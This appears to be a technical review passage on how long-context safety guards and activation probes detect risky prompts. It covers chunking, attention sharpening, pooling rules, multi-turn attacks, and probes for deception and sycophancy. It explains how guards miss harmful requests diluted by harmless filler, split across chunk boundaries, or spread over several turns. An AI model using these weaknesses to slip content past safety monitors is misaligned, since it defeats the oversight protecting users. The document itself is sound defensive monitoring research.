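False alarms add up over chunks as they do over tokens. If a guard flags 1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another, it flags 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, of harmless texts with 64 chunks. To keep the rate for the whole text at 1%, the guard could flag only about one harmless chunk in 6,400. Current guards have much higher false alarm rates on standard tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average of 4.3% for a small open guard on seven prompt-safety benchmarks. At that rate, the guard would flag 94% of harmless texts with 64 independent chunks. The rate should be lower on ordinary documents, because the benchmarks include harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

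In the LongGuard tests, the false alarm rate with 512-word chunks rose from 14.2% for a single chunk to 34.9% for 64. If the chunks were independent, each added chunk of filler caused a false alarm about 0.4% of the time. But Chen and colleagues had filtered the filler beforehand, and nobody filters a user's documents this way. At 1% per added chunk, the false alarm rate for 64 chunks would have been 54%.

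Flagging filler also inflates recall, because the benchmark counts an unsafe text as detected even if the guard flagged the wrong chunk. When all the filler in long texts was masked, the six guards recognised only 70% of the unsafe passages, so the 95% recall with 64-word chunks probably includes many texts in which the guard flagged only filler.

Requiring two flagged chunks would cut the false alarm rate in the 1% example from 47% to 13%, but the guard would then miss most sixty-word requests, because they usually lie in one chunk. An operator could instead compare the highest margin among the chunks with a threshold set on long harmless documents, as with a max-pooling probe. Chen and colleagues used only the guards' ordinary verdicts.

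### Evidence cut at a boundary

A chunk boundary can split the request. For a sixty-word request at a random position, the chance of a split is 59/W, where W is the chunk length in words. That is 92% for 64-word chunks, 46% for 128, 23% for 256 and 12% for 512. The larger piece has at least half the words, which may be enough to detect a request that repeats its subject. Detection may still fail if the first piece names a poison and the second asks how to give it to someone.

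Overlapping chunks solve this for short passages. If each chunk has W tokens and a new one starts every s tokens, any passage of up to W − s + 1 tokens fits completely inside at least one chunk. With chunks of 1,024 tokens starting every 512, that covers passages of up to 513 tokens. The guard processes about twice as many tokens and gives about twice as many verdicts. False alarms should increase by less than a factor of two, because overlapping chunks share half their text and will often get the same verdict.

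Overlapping chunks can't join two pieces of evidence that are further apart than the length of a chunk. The LongGuard tests don't measure this loss, because each unsafe passage in them is complete by itself and in one place.

### Existing safeguards with 300-word chunks

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested chunking on four safeguards from Meta and OpenAI in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They combined each of 94 hateful texts with three harmless news passages of 250 to 350 words, placing the hateful text second. They screened the result with a safeguard, either whole or in chunks of at most 300 words, and then asked language models to translate it.

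The researchers counted harmful translations, so a text could fail to produce one either because the safeguard blocked it or because the model refused. The table gives the results for Qwen3, which rarely refused, so the rates of harmful translation are close to the safeguards' own miss rates.

| Safeguard | Hateful text alone | With news text, screened whole | With news text, 300-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
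| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0% | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Adding three news passages made the Llama Guard models miss most of the harmful texts, and chunking recovered most of the loss. LongGuard found a smaller drop for Llama Guard 3 at a similar length, from 66% recall at 256 words to 38% at 1,024. Both tests show that about a thousand words of harmless text can seriously weaken this guard.

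Chu and colleagues used the Moderation API to select the harmful texts, which guaranteed its perfect score on the texts alone. This selection may also have given it an advantage over the other safeguards when news surrounded the texts. Chu and colleagues also used the same three news passages every time, so if the software split the input strictly every 300 words, the first boundary fell at the same distance from the start of every hateful text.

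The results show how many misses chunking prevents, but the test included no harmless documents, so it didn't measure how many false alarms chunking adds. A safeguard that flagged every chunk would have missed nothing and scored a perfect 0%.

### Finding the heads that still notice the passage

Head sharpening relies on attention heads that favour the unsafe passage even in long text. To find them, Chen and colleagues compare how densely a head's attention covers the passage and the filler:

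σ = (attention on passage / passage tokens) / (attention on filler / filler tokens)

If a head gives 10% of its attention to a 60-token passage, 50% to 40,000 tokens of filler and the rest to the guard's template, σ is 133. The average passage token gets 133 times as much attention as the average filler token. If the two averages are equal, σ is 1. When all passage tokens have one score and all filler tokens have another, σ is e^D regardless of the amount of filler, where D is again the score gap.

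Chen and colleagues rank all the heads in a guard by σ at each of the eight text lengths, then average the ranks into a stability score:

stability = average over lengths of (1 − rank / number of heads)

In a guard with 1,000 heads, a head that ranks tenth at all eight prompt lengths has a stability score of 0.99, while one that ranks first at four lengths and 500th at the other four scores 0.75. Most of the 5% of heads with the highest stability are 40% to 70% of the way through the model's layers.

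These heads resemble the "retrieval heads" already found in general language models. According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), researchers originally identified retrieval heads by planting an answer in irrelevant text and checking which heads copied it. A head counted as copying a token if its attention peaked on that token in the planted answer while the model was writing it. A guard doesn't copy the passage into its verdict, so a density ratio suits it better.

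*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination of stable ranking and shrinking attention in a task unrelated to safety. A Qwen3 model had to follow a path through a graph by looking up one connection after another in a long list. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but their total attention to it fell sharply, so too little of the relevant text reached the output.

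### What fine-tuning changed in the heads

Chen and colleagues also compared each guard with its base model, the general model it was fine-tuned from. At the longest length, the rank correlation between heads in the two models was between 0.75 and 0.96, where 1 would mean identical order. The top 5% of heads supplied a larger share of all the attention on the unsafe passage in the guard than in the base model, by 8 to 20 percentage points. The guard's own top heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the base model's own top heads did.

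They conclude that fine-tuning strengthens existing heads instead of creating new ones. The correlations support this for the ranking as a whole, but it is less clear for the top heads. They also report an overlap index of 0.09 to 0.47, presumably between the top heads of each guard and those of its base model. If so, and if the two sets are the same size, a guard and its base share only 17% to 63% of their top heads. An engineer should therefore look for the heads in the guard itself.

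Chen and colleagues increased the top heads' attention to the passage by different amounts. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, quadrupling it by 3.8, and multiplying it by eight by 6.4. Doing the same to random heads made almost no difference. The steady increase in recall is good evidence that the top heads carry information the verdict depends on, but a real service can't use this method because it requires knowing where the unsafe passage is.

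### Sharpening the heads

Sharpening needs no such knowledge. It lowers the softmax temperature in the chosen heads, which widens the lead of the tokens each head already scores highest. Suppose a head scores a 60-token passage 4 points above the rest of a 43,600-token text. The passage gets 7% of the head's attention. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 8 and raises the share to 80%, while multiplying the passage's attention by eight would raise it only to 38%. With a gap of 1, sharpening raises the share only from 0.4% to 1%, so it helps only in heads that already score the passage well above the rest of the text.

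Chen and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in the top 1%, 5% or 10% of heads. At 32,768 words, the best combination, a temperature of 0.5 in the top 10% of heads, raised the average F1 from 40.2 to 56.2, less than half the gain from chunking. A temperature of 0.1 in the same heads raised it only to 48.6, and at 256 words it lowered F1 from 82.7 to 79.0. Very sharp attention can discard context that the guard needs.

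One reason for the limited gain may be that σ doesn't count attention to the guard's template. Many attention heads give most of their weight to a few fixed tokens, often the first one in the input. Chen and colleagues argue that choosing heads by σ excludes such heads. But a head could give 99% of its weight to the template and still have a high σ, as long as the remaining 1% favoured the passage over the filler. In the guards' own top 5% of heads, the passage received on average only 3% to 15% of the attention at the longest length. If template tokens have the highest scores in some of these heads, sharpening moves weight towards the template rather than the passage.

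The other 90% to 99% of heads also stay as diluted as before, and they may matter. *SEAL* (2025) reduced the influence of heads whose removal had improved a language model's retrieval. A 10% reduction raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%.

Ye and colleagues' method changes every attention head. At each step of writing an answer, it averages the attention of the retrieval heads and selects the tokens that together receive at least 95% of it, up to 8,192 tokens. It then adds a constant to those tokens' scores in all heads. This improved results on two long-text benchmarks by up to a relative 25% at 128,000 tokens, and increased computation by roughly 4% to 6% for an 8,000-token answer. Ye and colleagues tested the method on reasoning tasks, so its effect on a guard's verdict is unknown.

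### Choosing settings by length

The best chunk size and the best temperature both vary with text length. Chen and colleagues therefore built a routing table for each guard and each repair. The table has 16 entries, one for each combination of eight lengths and two kinds of text, user prompts and model responses. Each entry holds the setting with the highest F1 on a development part of the benchmark, and it can also say to leave the guard alone. In use, the system works as follows:

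1. Run the original guard on the whole text.
2. If its verdict is "unsafe", keep that verdict and stop.
3. Otherwise, look up the setting for this length and kind of text.
4. If the table says to leave the guard alone, keep the original result. If not, run the repaired guard and use its verdict.

Because of step 2, the repair can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe" but never the reverse, so it can't lose a correct detection or remove a false alarm.

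Most of the benefit comes from chunking itself. It raised the average score over five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2 when each guard used one fixed setting for everything, and to 83.6 with the full routing procedure. Keeping the original unsafe verdicts added only about 0.1 points to the rest of the table. This rule could matter more in real prompts, where a guard reading the whole text may connect evidence from different chunks.

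### Gains, false alarms and cost

The five test sets are the held-out part of the benchmark, two adversarial sets, and two sets of padded model responses. The table shows how many points each repair added to a guard's average score.

| Guard | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | +22.7 | +6.2 |
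| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Chunking raised the scores of four guards by more than 20 points and barely changed the other two, so the average describes neither group well. Chen and colleagues call those two already robust, which is truer of these test sets than of very long text. In the main benchmark, recall for Qwen3Guard, one of the two, fell to 33.5% at 32,768 words. On that benchmark alone, chunking raised its F1 by 4.9 points. Its scores on the two sets of model responses didn't change, probably because the routing table didn't assign chunking to it there.

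Some of the largest gains come from fixing the output format. On one adversarial set, YuFeng-XGuard's recall rose from 10.6% to 100%, but 88.1% of its original outputs contained no readable verdict. Without that set, its average gain from chunking would be 6 points instead of 22.7. The two adversarial sets contain only unsafe texts, so any increase in flagging raises the score. This did not inflate the overall average, because the gains on the three mixed sets were at least as large.

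The next table gives the average safe recall of the six guards on those three sets.

| Test set | Original | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard benchmark | 83.1% | 70.6% | 78.1% |
| Padded responses from Qwen3Guard's test set | 73.7% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Padded responses from ReasoningShield's test set | 75.2% | 76.3% | 84.2% |

On the benchmark, the false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening. Safe recall increased on the other sets even though the routing procedure never withdraws an alarm. This is probably because the benchmark counts unreadable outputs as errors, so safe recall went up if the original guard gave no readable verdict on a harmless text and the repaired guard answered "safe".

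The benchmark results imply that chunking raised unsafe recall from roughly 55% to 85%. If one long prompt in a thousand is risky and the same error rates apply, then in 100,000 prompts chunking would catch about 30 more of the 100 risky ones and flag about 12,500 more harmless ones. The harmless passages came from safety benchmarks and include many borderline cases, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. An operator could also choose the routing table's entries to keep false alarms under a limit instead of to maximize F1.

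Chunking made the guards process 1.44 times as many tokens as one ordinary run at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768 words. Sharpening required between 1.48 and 1.76 times as many. Both totals include the first run on the whole text, and a text that the original guard flags needs no second run. Most prompts in real traffic are harmless, so nearly every long prompt would need both runs, and sharpening would require close to twice as many tokens as an ordinary run. Chunking requires more, probably because the guard's template has to accompany every chunk. Token counts somewhat overstate the difference in computation, because attention compares pairs of tokens and short chunks contain far fewer pairs.

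Chunking also works with a guard available only through another company's service, whereas sharpening requires access to the guard's attention scores.

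## When does ignoring tokens discard evidence that matters?

Sparsification relies on a few tokens containing enough evidence to decide whether a prompt is risky. They do when someone pastes a dangerous request into an encyclopedia document, but may not when the risk depends on how several passages relate to one another.

Suppose a man plans his weekend in a long chat. He asks when a yoga class ends and, many messages later, which café has a view of the studio door. In between, he complains that a court has ordered him to stay away from his former wife, who teaches the class. Each passage is ordinary alone, and only the combination suggests stalking. Surrounding text can also make an alarming phrase innocent. "I'll burn this house down tonight" is worrying alone, but not as a line in a play that the user wants help punctuating.

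### How pooling rules combine passages

Suppose a probe gives a score of 1 to one token in each of the three passages (the class, the café and the court order) and 0 to every other token. The last column uses MultiMax, which adds up each head's highest score, with one head per passage.

| What the chat mentions | Sum of scores | Highest score | MultiMax, three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order, once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
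| Court order, three times | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Court order, class and café | 3 | 1 | 3 |

All three chats have the same highest score, so hard max can't distinguish them. Neither the sum nor the mean distinguishes three different passages from one repeated passage, and the mean also shrinks as the chat gets longer. MultiMax identifies the third chat at any length. A probe can therefore ignore nearly every token and still combine evidence from several places. To learn this, it needs training examples whose labels depend on the combination of passages.

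To classify the play correctly, a classifier has to let harmless context count against the alarming phrase. Suppose each of the threat's ten tokens has a value of 4, and each of the other 90 tokens in the prompt has a value of −1 because it looks like fiction. The mean is −0.5, but the maximum is 4. An attention probe also outputs almost 4 if it gives each threat token an attention score 8 points above every other token's. Unlike a maximum over values, attention can learn to use the context. If the word "play" has a value of −4 and an attention score 3 points above that of each threat token, the output falls to about −1.3.

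### Conversations that become harmful gradually

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on synthetic conversations about cybersecurity. The risky ones begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become explicitly malicious over several turns. The harmless ones progress similarly but never become malicious.

| Classifier | Missed | False alarms | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
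| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% | 5 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% | 46 |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% | 2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 4.92% | 3 |
| MultiMax | 30.50% | 3.28% | 2 |
| Rolling attention | 26.25% | 11.48% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 13.51% | 19.67% | 12 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages, which are all multiples of 1/61. With about 61 harmless conversations, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 0.9% to 11% for MultiMax and 5.7% to 22% for rolling attention, so the two rates may not differ. The miss rates are more precise because they seem to be based on 259 risky conversations (they are multiples of 1/259), although the study lists 320 in its test set.

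The mean uses every token, yet it missed the most risky conversations, probably because the harmless early turns diluted the malicious later ones. The moving average instead flagged too many harmless conversations. It flags a conversation if any short stretch looks like an attack, and most harmless discussions of security seem to contain such a stretch. A probe trained with attention and then switched to MultiMax behaved similarly, missing 2.70% of the risky conversations but flagging 43 of the 61 harmless ones.

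Rolling attention and MultiMax missed far more of these multi-turn attacks than attacks in prompts of nearly a million tokens, where their miss rates were 3.03% and 0.4%, so length cannot explain the difference. They may miss them because the evidence is spread over several turns, and a ten-token window is too short to contain two substantial turns. But the conversations also end in explicit malice, which should be detectable within a single window. Another possible cause is limited training data, since only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. Adding conversations that never become explicit would help the test separate these explanations.

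Flash missed about half as many harmful conversations as rolling attention. It may be better at relating one turn to another, but it also flagged more harmless conversations, so some of its advantage may come from flagging more often overall.

### When training and test data are alike

The Gemini team also compared its pooling rules on public datasets, using activations from the nine-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2. The tasks included judging whether statements were true, making moral judgements and sorting news by subject. In each task, the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The study's text mentions 12 datasets, but its results table lists nine.

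Ordinary attention had the highest median AUROC in that table, 0.983. AlphaEvolve's final design nearly matched it, and MultiMax and rolling attention both scored 0.979. The gap was widest on a dataset of commonsense moral judgements, where attention scored 0.94, MultiMax 0.92, rolling attention 0.91, and a probe trained with rolling attention and then switched to MultiMax 0.89. Making a moral judgement may require more of the text than identifying the subject of a news story, though the study did not test this explanation.

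These results provide little evidence about mean pooling. The team's linear probe scored only 0.81, which they attribute to training settings chosen for much larger probes. A simple linear classifier from earlier work scored 0.95 on the same datasets.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that attention probes may be the best choice where deployment data closely resemble the training data. But choosing rolling attention instead would lower median AUROC by less than half a point on these datasets, none of which involves detecting risky prompts. The same choice cut the miss rate on long prompts from 88% to 3%, so the loss is small by comparison if an operator expects long documents.

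### Four pooling rules on short replies

A comparison from September 2026, *When Do Model Internals Help?*, is more relevant to risk. It trained four probes to detect unsafe replies from activations of the language model Qwen2.5-32B. The probes read both the prompt and the reply. One took the mean, one used the last token, one took the highest average in any window of 16 tokens, and one used attention.

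In the streaming test, each probe scored a reply repeatedly as the model wrote it and raised an alarm the first time the score crossed the threshold. For the last two columns, smaller models wrote the replies, and the researchers fed those replies through Qwen2.5-32B to obtain activations.

| Pooling | AUROC, complete replies | Caught while streaming | False alarms while streaming | AUROC, 1.5-billion model's replies | AUROC, 4-billion reasoning model's replies |
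|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Highest 16-token average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 0.935 | 0.722 |

The mean probe scored best on complete replies from the original model, by 0.010 to 0.017. Some of this lead may come from unequal training, because the mean and last-token probes were trained for 200 passes over the data and the other two for only one. On replies from the smaller models, the windowed probe beat the mean probe by more than 0.1 despite its shorter training.

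The windowed probe also did best in streaming. A mean changes as a reply grows because it averages over more tokens at each check. The windowed probe had a false alarm rate of 1.7%, compared with 8.1% for the mean. The streaming test had only 172 safe replies, so these rates represent about three and 14 false alarms, but the difference is unlikely to be chance.

### Learning which tokens to weight

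Attention came last on complete replies in that comparison. It also did worse than the mean in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026), which describes each activation by its angles to a shared set of 600 example activations. Each dataset in that study had 600 labelled replies for training, with many more safe than unsafe.

The researchers suggest that this imbalance especially harms attention, because training on few unsafe replies puts little pressure on the probe to find the tokens that indicate they are unsafe. Weighting the two classes equally in training helped attention substantially but changed the mean's AUROC by between +0.4 and −2.1 points, which fits this explanation.

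Imbalance can't be the only cause, though, because attention came close to the mean on the same imbalanced task with ordinary activations. Something about the relative representations must also make the useful tokens harder to find. The researchers leave open whether more data would close the gap.

### Evidence that disappears before the last token

A probe that reads only the last token is an extreme case of ignoring tokens. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless requests in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests from a separate test set. When adversarial text surrounded the same requests, the probes caught 72% on Llama, 87% on Mistral and 64% on OLMo.

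Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Software could locate the original request word for word in 87 of the missed prompts for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo. In all of these, at least one token of the request scored above the 0.5 threshold. The highest score within the request averaged between 0.95 and 1.00, while the last token averaged between 0.12 and 0.17. With plain requests, the last token's score stayed high. The abstract describes the evidence as distributed across earlier tokens, but these measurements show only that a request can score high where it appears and low at the end.

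Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every adversarial prompt, but also every harmless prompt in XSTest, which tests innocent uses of alarming words. Since harmless prompts also contain high-scoring tokens, a high score inside a harmful request does not prove that the probe has recognised the harm, which weakens the evidence from the earlier tokens too. Comparing those tokens' scores with scores from harmless passages of the same length in the same prompts would help to settle whether it has.

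Doda's probes were trained only on last-token activations, which can differ systematically from those of other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes the same problem. There, last-token readings beat max pooling in every comparison, but the max pooling applied a direction fitted at the last token to all the others. The paper concludes that such a direction doesn't transfer well, and leaves open how a direction fitted on all tokens would do. Doda's 100% false alarm rate likewise shows what happens when an engineer changes the pooling rule without retraining the probe. A probe trained with max pooling might do much better.

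A larger probe did not reliably help either. Doda's probes first reduce each activation to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection of the adversarial prompts from 72% to 78% on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral and lowered it from 64% to 56% on OLMo. Doda also found that the 64-number probes could use very little of the average difference between missed prompts and harmless ones. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the difference's squared length lay in the directions available to the probes, compared with about 1.6% for a random direction if the activations have 4,096 numbers.

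### Modelling the whole sequence

As a further diagnostic, Doda modelled the sequence of activations across the user's text. The method first compresses each activation to 64 numbers. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful requests and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the product of a process that moves between unseen states, each with its own typical activations. Each of these models had two states. For a sequence z of T tokens, the score is

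s = (1/T) [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless)]

A positive score means the model of harmful requests fits the sequence better. Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training requests. With that threshold, the method caught 97% to 98% of the adversarial prompts, including 236 of the 250 that the last-token probe had missed on Llama. It flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the last-token probes.

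This suggests that the tokens before the last one contain useful evidence, but it doesn't show that their order matters. Unlike the last-token probe, the method uses all the user's tokens and models the transitions between them. Comparing it with a mean-pooling or attention probe trained on the same tokens would separate these two effects, but Doda does not do this.

The score can also be diluted, because dividing by T makes it an average over tokens. Among the harmless XSTest prompts, longer ones tended to score as riskier, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector, and lists tests with controlled prompt lengths as future work.

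### Can one activation summarise a passage?

Sparse pooling may keep information from the tokens it ignores, because attention inside the monitored model has already mixed information across tokens. One activation may therefore represent a relation between several passages. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found an example in language models answering factual questions with several correct answers. In the final layers, attention at the last token combined the results of recalling the answers and suppressing some of them. That task differs from detecting risk, and a model has to combine these results to choose its next word.

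A test of deception gives more direct support. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used 27 scenarios, each with two versions. The assistant gives the same reply to the same question in both, but different background information makes the reply honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probes read only the reply, yet four of the five reached an AUROC above 0.95, including one that read a single token. Since the replies were identical, the signal must have come from context that attention had carried forward. The set is small, at 54 examples, and on a larger set of role-playing scenarios, where the wording of the reply also differed, the best probe reached only 0.706.

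The same study tested sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false claim, so the correct label depends on both the claim and the reply. Last-token probes had the highest AUROCs on familiar subjects, about 0.975, and one of them had the highest on arithmetic claims, 0.879. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word, so averaging diluted the evidence.

Part of these scores may come from detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agreed with a true claim. A probe that detected only agreement would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.855 on data with the same proportions, because it would rank sycophantic replies above every disagreement and tie them with the honest agreements. The score on familiar subjects is well above 0.855, but the score on arithmetic is not. The researchers did not separately test whether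 the probes could tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

Last-token probes do worse on high-stakes conversations. The evidence is spread across the conversation's description of the situation, and nothing requires the model to summarise it at the last token.

These results support the reply best when the relevant context is nearby and the probe reads a token where the model has had to use it. They support it much less when the probe reads a fixed position in a long conversation. A probe that selects its own tokens is more likely to succeed, but the high miss rates on the Gemini conversations suggest that it still often fails.

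The order of the passages also matters, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the yoga example, the activations in the café question can reflect the court order and the class, since both came earlier. In the play, the threat's activations can reflect a request for help with punctuation only if the request came before the script. If it comes after, a probe that keeps only the highest score will score the line as if the request were absent.
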